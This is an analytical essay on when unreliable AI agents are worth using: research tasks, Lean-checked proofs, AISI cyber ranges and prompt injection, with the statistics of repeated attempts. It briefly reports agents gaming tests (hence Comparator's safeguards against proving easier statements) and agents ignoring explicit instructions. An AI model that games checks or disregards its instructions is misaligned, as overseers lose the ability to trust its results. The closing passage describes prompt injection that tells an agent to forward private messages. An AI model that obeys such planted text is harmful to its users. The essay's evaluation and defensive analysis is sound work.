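The unadjusted 80% horizon for October equals Naam's adjusted figure, but the match means little because the curve has to extend far below two hours to reach 80%. The horizon would be 24 minutes if the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, and 10 minutes if it were 37%. Treating a tenth of the tasks as impossible would raise the horizon to 26 minutes.

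Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected. This is consistent with the table, where the 80% horizon barely changes between March and October. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than the 129-day doubling time in METR's data. Agents improved most on longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. A researcher who checks everything could therefore delegate much longer tasks than before, but an operator who needs a high success rate would see little benefit.

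#### Human timing and context

Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, but he argues that gaps of 33 and 41 times are too large for that difference to explain. He adds that AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, also predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work.

The effect could be larger, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, Naam's 16 minutes would equal 80 minutes to 4.8 hours of a contractor's time. The benchmark estimate would still be about two to seven times too long. For Google, the same correction would leave a gap of about two to eight times.

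Missing context may explain some of the rest. METR gives its agents complete instructions, but a researcher who expects to follow up can send a colleague or an agent a very short request. A colleague can draw on months of shared work to fill in what the request leaves out, while an agent may fail because nobody told it which data set to use. Its success rate without help could rise if researchers wrote longer instructions, but writing them would reduce the time saved by delegating.

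Agents may also be worse at real work for reasons other than timing. Before Gemini 4 launched, Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that some people with direct access to the model found it weaker in real work than on benchmarks. Google disputed that it was underperforming.

Naam is right that a company cannot tell from a benchmark horizon which of its own tasks an agent will complete. His 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are weaker evidence about the agents' abilities, because they partly reflect differences in timing, instructions and tools, and rely on an extrapolated benchmark score. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent unattended should still start from the results on real tasks, where all of these differences affect the outcome.

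### Two open-ended research questions

The tasks in OpenAI's data usually have a clear goal that a researcher has already chosen. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project, including choosing what to try. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is the team's account of the experiment.

The team found two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have learned the results in training or looked them up. The authors wrote down each paper's main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to investigate the questions and write their own papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and clearly rejected both.

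Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it.

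The agents also had AI tools that reviewed their drafts and found many of the problems the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of doing better experiments, so better error detection alone would not have fixed the papers. A human supervisor who saw the same reviews on the second day could have told the agents to go back to a more promising idea.

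Two failures are only weak evidence about a success rate. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such projects would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The logs are stronger evidence than the two rejections, because both agents made similar mistakes of judgement and ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on paper length.

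OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of work for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, they said that all the core ideas they named came from people, while models helped carry them out. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

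Agents that can't complete a research project alone may still make research faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

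Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon become more important. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

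METR estimated the doubling from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR allowed a wider range, 1.3 to 3, in its overall judgement. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

The effect may be smaller than it looks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

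Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's claims, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

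Even if the 12-fold figure were right for some tasks, it would be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole. A researcher who became 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half would get about 1.8 times as much done. OpenAI likewise expects that in its own research, the tasks agents can't do will take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck.

Code output has the same limitation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026) argued that this does not mean eight times as much research, but calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

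### How agents that often fail can save time

As in the GDPval cost analysis, an agent that usually fails can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes 30 minutes. The agent succeeds without help 46% of the time, and the researcher recognises every failure and redoes the task. On average, the researcher then spends:

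30 + 0.54 × 180 = 127 minutes

This is 1.4 times as fast as doing everything by hand. Now suppose the researcher first spends 20 minutes trying to put each failed attempt right, and half of these interventions work. Only 27% of the tasks need redoing from scratch, so the average time is:

30 + 0.54 × 20 + 0.27 × 180 = 89 minutes

| Method | Researcher's time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 180 minutes | 1.0× |
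| One attempt, then redo failures | 127 minutes | 1.4× |
| One attempt, one intervention, then redo remaining failures | 89 minutes | 2.0× |

The agent succeeds without help 46% of the time in both cases, but interventions raise its success rate to 73%. The calculation also assumes that the researcher does something else while the agent works. Researchers often run several agents at once, so they don't have to wait for any one of them.

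If the agent gets a single attempt, delegation stops saving time once the instructions and checking take more than about 83 minutes. For inference code, where the success rate is 25%, even 30 minutes of instructions and checking would leave a speed-up of only 1.1×. These figures leave out the cost of running agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

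Quick checks can help a lot when agents rewrite research software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects by OpenAI and academic partners, mostly in biology. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 pieces from yeast cells and got the same result for more than 99.8% of them. The agents worked quickly on well-defined tasks like this, but they could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so the researchers spent more time on verification.

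Many experiments have no older program to compare with, so a researcher may accept a false result. Suppose the researcher misses one failure in ten in the three-hour example with one attempt and no interventions. About 5% of all tasks would end in an undetected failure, and the agent would stop saving time if each of these led to more than about 19 hours of later work. A false result could easily create that much work if a team used it to plan its next experiments.

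## Mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs

In a test that Epoch AI published in September 2026, an agent running GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open mathematical problems, or about 3%. That success rate can be enough for unattended use, because a program checked the proofs and nobody had to read the failed attempts.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the steps before it. Epoch AI and OpenAI use one called Lean, a programming language for writing both theorems and their proofs.

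To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and note that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, the proof must use the definition of an even number and the rule for taking out a common factor. Lean would reject a proof that gave the sum as 2mn. A small core program called the kernel does the final check.

Human referees accept many steps in a proof as obvious, and any of them could be wrong. Lean requires a derivation for each one. A proof can use theorems from Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, but if a standard result is missing, somebody has to prove it in Lean first. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points in the plane. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Mathlib lacked one difficult theorem.

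Test suites for code are weaker checks than Lean proofs, since they cover only some possible inputs, while a Lean proof about all whole numbers covers every whole number.

### The FrontierMath Erdős test

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. For Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those he considered hardest and most interesting, and included only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

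In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, each agent received a problem as a Lean statement and had to prove either the statement or its negation. It had one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no human help or internet access, but it could use other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, and it could check its drafts in Lean as often as its budget allowed.

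A program called Comparator then judged the submitted proof:

1. It compiled the proof in an isolated environment, so that hidden code could not change the verdict.
2. It compared the theorem and all the definitions behind it with a trusted copy, in case the agent had proved something easier.
3. It rejected any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so an agent could not simply assume the result.
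4. It ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, without relying on the agent's own check.

These precautions are necessary because agents sometimes cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Lean and Comparator could still contain bugs, but Epoch AI expects that they will extremely rarely accept a false proof.

One of Astra's two solutions concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was very close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours suffice when the parts are close enough to needing two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the problems.

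The 3% may understate the models' mathematical ability, because an agent that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't write the proof in Lean within its budget.

### The cost of a solved problem

The expected cost of a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate it at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

The actual bill was higher because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software applied those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem for $405, but the benchmark does not count it because the cost exceeded the limit. Including failed attempts, the total was about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of the three solutions.

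Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
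| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | no solution |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so failed attempts account for about 98% of the money. The additional attempts cost more than $180,000 and solved only two new problems, or over $90,000 per problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so repeating them did not add to the number of problems solved. An agent that solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so three failures do not show that it cannot solve the problem.

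All of these failures wasted only computing resources. Each unsuccessful attempt in the benchmark run ended when the budget ran out, without producing a verified proof for anyone to read. The agents had no network access, so they could not damage anything outside the test.

If every attempt had ended in a plausible written proof that took $2,000 worth of an expert's time to assess, the cost of a solution would have risen from about $10,000 to $78,000, even if the expert never made a mistake.

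Other attempts have since solved many more of the problems. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

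The roughly 9% obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 is not a reliable success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The model may therefore have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. All ten results in OpenAI's August release had one, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

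OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to address problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

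More errors could spread in the same way. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) studied 38 of the families and found manuscripts that depend on other unverified manuscripts. One of its highest priorities for human checking is a proof that concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reported in late November that this proof was still unchecked and hard to understand. The number theorist Dongryul Kim had already found that the result simplified his own research. If the proof is wrong, any work that relies on it will be in doubt.

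Mathematicians have not yet judged most of the collection. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean check.

#### The cost of checking by hand

If 5% of the 216 unformalised main results were seriously wrong, experts would have to read all 216 to find the 11 or so bad proofs. Poor writing makes the reading slower. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

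Once a Lean proof exists, checking it takes only computer time, while a written proof needs expert referees. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems with unpublished solutions, 30 experts assessed 39 written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that ratio, the 216 results would need about 166 referees, and the next collection would require the same effort again.

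AI reviewers can find some of the errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI referee called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

Several AI reviews can also miss the same error, so an operator can't assume a written proof is correct just because several models have approved it. In another case, 12 rounds of checking with Claude and OpenAI models found no errors in a draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. These cases are selected successes, so they don't show how often OSVerify itself misses an error.

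### Questions that a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the theorem the mathematician had in mind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project that translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean. People wrote and reviewed the statements, but AI audits still found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers. The team fixed them before publication. Formal Conjectures, the collection that supplied 50 of the FrontierMath Erdős statements, had 3,604 statements in early October and had received 511 fixes for such mistakes.

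This problem is more serious when success rates are low. Suppose an agent solves 3% of correctly stated problems, while 2% of all statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove or disprove. About 40% of its accepted proofs would be for misstated problems. But people need to recheck only the statements the agent solves. Bloom has studied Astra's five solutions and written informal explanations of them.

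Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously settled only four. For one of the others, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

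The written proof may also differ from the Lean version. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found places where the paper makes a stronger claim than the code proves, so the code does not fully verify the written proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

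Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about. According to Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI did solve were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He selected important problems for the benchmark in advance, which makes the value of solving them clearer.

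### How low the success rate can be

If a checker rejects every wrong proof, the break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a solution. For a solution worth $100,000, an agent that costs $300 per attempt needs to succeed more than 0.3% of the time.

The agent has to succeed more often when the check is weaker. The table assumes that accepting a wrong result costs $100,000 and that every failed attempt produces a result that the check could accept.

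| Wrong results accepted | Success rate needed at $300 per attempt | Success rate needed at $3,000 per attempt | Accepted results that are correct, at a 3% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 76% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 38% |
| 100% (no check) | 50% | 52% | 3% |

The success rate an agent needs therefore depends on the cost of an attempt and the quality of the check. At $300 per attempt, an agent that succeeds 3% of the time is worth running even if the check accepts 1% of wrong results, but about a quarter of the accepted results would be false. If the check accepts 5% of wrong results, the agent loses money. At $3,000 per attempt, the agent would break even only with a perfect check.

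## Security tasks where attempts can be repeated

An attack that works on a company's network 30% of the time is a good method, because the attacker can keep trying and only needs to get in once. Stopping 70% of attempts therefore does little to protect the network if the attempts continue. As with Lean proofs, success is also easy to recognise, because at the end of an attempt the attacker either controls the network or doesn't.

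### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

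AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

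Pass@k, introduced in the first section, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 97% chance in ten. If each attempt has a 60% chance, the attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, an attacker would need ten attempts for an even chance of success, while at 65%, two attempts would give an 88% chance. The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview also overlap, so some of the improvement from three successes to six may be luck.

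Attempts are cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had even a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would succeed. But V4-Pro gets less far through the network than models from 2025, and if it can't do one of the necessary steps, repeating the attempt won't help.

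### Later results

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

By August, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had also finished The Last Ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reports that the model succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

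AISI also spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agent has to gain administrative control of the part of a company's network that holds its research. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the agent to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

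On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

The last column of the table treats each observed rate as the true one and assumes independent attempts.

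| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 29 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 9 |
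| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above 78%. For an attacker, the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters, because a second attempt raises a 78% chance of success to 95%.

A typical successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

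AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. A set-up mistake also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. An attacker outside a real network would first have to get that access. If they got it in one attempt out of ten and then always succeeded, the whole attack would succeed 10% of the time.

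The simulated company also had no cloud services and no staff using its computers, unlike most real companies. Some differences make the test harder than real life, though. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

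### When repeated attempts are not independent

The 97% figure for ten attempts applies to an attacker who targets the same network under the same conditions each time. AISI comes close to this in its tests by resetting the range and running the same model again.

Applying the 30% to other networks in the same way would be wrong. If an agent always succeeds against some companies' networks and never against others, an attacker who fails against one company gains nothing by trying there again. Success can depend sharply on the target. For example, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy.

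The security company Irregular found a similar division between tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). These percentages are shares of tasks, so an attacker can't assume that each new attempt on the same target has a 38% chance of success.

An attacker without a particular target can move on to another company if an attempt fails. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra could take over only 5% of real networks, and an attacker tried it once on each of 200 companies at $168 per attempt. The attacker would spend $33,600 and take over ten networks on average, for $3,360 each. The attacker would be almost certain to take over at least one network, even though each company would have a 95% chance of being safe. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that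 the newest models could take over some British companies' networks on their own.

Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from them. A failed attempt may show which parts of a network are weak, making the next one more likely to succeed. Attackers can also use more tokens on each attempt. AISI found that agents kept getting further through its ranges as they were given more tokens, with no sign of a limit. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time with 100 million tokens could therefore succeed more often with 200 million, and the defender doesn't know how many an attacker will use.

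*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also found large differences between runs of the same agent on an open set of simulated networks from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. This makes the agent unreliable for a company testing its own defences, since a run that finds no weakness may have missed one that the next run would find. The same variation helps an attacker, because each new run is another chance to find a weakness.

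### What detection changes

A defender who notices one attempt can stop the agent from making more. None of AISI's results come from tests with such a defender. The Last Ones has no defenders, and an agent there isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has software that automatically blocks some attacks, but no security team to investigate warnings or shut the intruder out.

The effect can be large. Suppose an attack would succeed 30% of the time if nobody interfered, and the defender has a fixed chance of noticing each attempt before it finishes. When the defender notices one, they lock the attacker out for good. If p is the success rate without a defender and D the chance of detection, each attempt succeeds with probability p(1 − D), and the chance of ever succeeding is:

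p(1 − D) / (p(1 − D) + D)

| Chance of detecting an attempt | Success in one attempt | Success within two attempts | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| 10% | 27% | 44% | 72% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 90% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

With a 50% chance of detection, the attacker gains little from further attempts after the second, because by then the defender has probably noticed. Even an agent that never fails technically succeeds only 10% of the time if the defender has a 90% chance of noticing it in time.

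Slower attacks give the defender more time to notice them. If a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour run has about a 20% chance of going unnoticed, and a 42.6-hour run about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5.3 hours and would have a 57% chance at that rate. Faster models will therefore be more dangerous even if their success rate on the range stays the same.

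Nobody has published a detection rate that could replace these assumed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AgentCyberRange's agents also left warning signs when they faced active defences. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the agents on AISI's ranges had no reason to avoid detection, so their noise does not show that they couldn't do so if they tried.

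Detection at one company does not protect the others, either. The attacker with 200 targets can move on to the next one after being locked out. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

### Finding flaws and the problem of false alarms

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before an attacker does. When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. But a defender has to find all the serious flaws, because an attacker needs only one.

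Suppose a program contains ten serious flaws. A defender whose agent has a 90% chance of finding each flaw has a 65% chance of missing at least one. If none of the flaws have been fixed, an attacker whose agent has only a 10% chance of finding each has the same 65% chance of finding at least one.

The defender also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 functions in a program, ten of which are vulnerable. It flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It reports nine real flaws and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its reports are correct.

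Because flaws are rare, the share of functions an agent judges correctly is a poor guide to whether anyone should use it. The agent in this example is right about 95% of the time, but an agent that called every function safe would be right 99% of the time and find no flaws.

If b is the share of functions that are vulnerable (the base rate), d the share of flaws detected and f the share of safe functions wrongly flagged, the share of reports that are correct is:

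bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| Vulnerable functions in 1,000 | Flaws detected | Safe functions flagged | Real reports | False reports | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Cutting the agent's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes almost half of its reports correct, while finding every flaw barely raises the share that are correct. The last row shows that once developers have fixed most of a project's flaws, almost all of the same agent's reports are false.

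Repeating the search can increase or reduce the number of false reports. If the agent examines every function five times and reports anything it flags at least once, it finds nearly all ten flaws but also sends about 224 false reports. If it examines each function twice and reports only what it flags both times, it sends eight real reports and two or three false ones. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes are independent. If it tends to misunderstand a function the same way each time, it will usually repeat the same false report, and the second examination will remove few of them.

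### Unconfirmed reports and confirmed ones

False reports take up the time of the people who receive them. A small team of volunteers handles security reports for curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that is built into a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

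AI produced only some of the bad reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that low-quality AI text made up about a fifth of that year's submissions, and wrote that each report took up three or four people, often for half an hour each. If one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, the team would spend 30 to 40 person-hours reading reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Someone using AI can produce a report in minutes and loses nothing if it is wrong, so even a very low success rate is worthwhile for the sender as long as the project pays rewards.

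A sender can remove most false reports by testing each report before sending it. For many flaws, the agent can produce an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can run the program on that input to check. Suppose this test confirms 80% of real flaws and 1% of false alarms. In the first example, the nine real and 50 false reports become about seven real ones and, on average, half a false one, so about 94% are correct. The test also removes about two real flaws that the agent found but could not demonstrate. That loss is worthwhile for a volunteer who has to read the reports, but the company that owns the program may prefer to see the unconfirmed ones as well.

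The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used this kind of test. Teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had added, and earned points for inputs that triggered them. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the added flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

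Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, on a similar search in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla classified 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

By Stenberg's criterion, about 20% of these reports were correct, only slightly above curl's earlier rate of 15%. But the other 90 were mostly real bugs without a security risk, and Mozilla fixed most of them. The reports came with test cases, so Mozilla's engineers could reproduce a problem quickly without first having to work out whether it existed. A security report that turns out to describe an ordinary bug wastes far less of a project's time than one about a problem that doesn't exist.

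DARPA's organisers knew which flaws they had added, so they could count the ones that the systems missed. The 22 vulnerabilities found in Firefox do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws it contained. Neither result shows that the code was safe afterwards.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn the Firefox flaws into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and only against a test version of the browser with some protections removed. A success rate well below 1% would be useless to most operators, but an attacker would have paid about $2,000 per working attack, so the low rate offers little protection if the remaining defences are weak.

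### Hostile instructions in web pages and email

An attacker can target an agent that reads web pages or email by putting instructions in the text, such as telling the agent to forward private messages. The agent may treat these instructions as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker does not need access to the company's network, because the agent already has it.

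If each hostile text has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and it costs an attacker almost nothing to send 100 emails. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 1%, a company would need an agent that is misled by no more than one hostile text in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test attempts with no successes.

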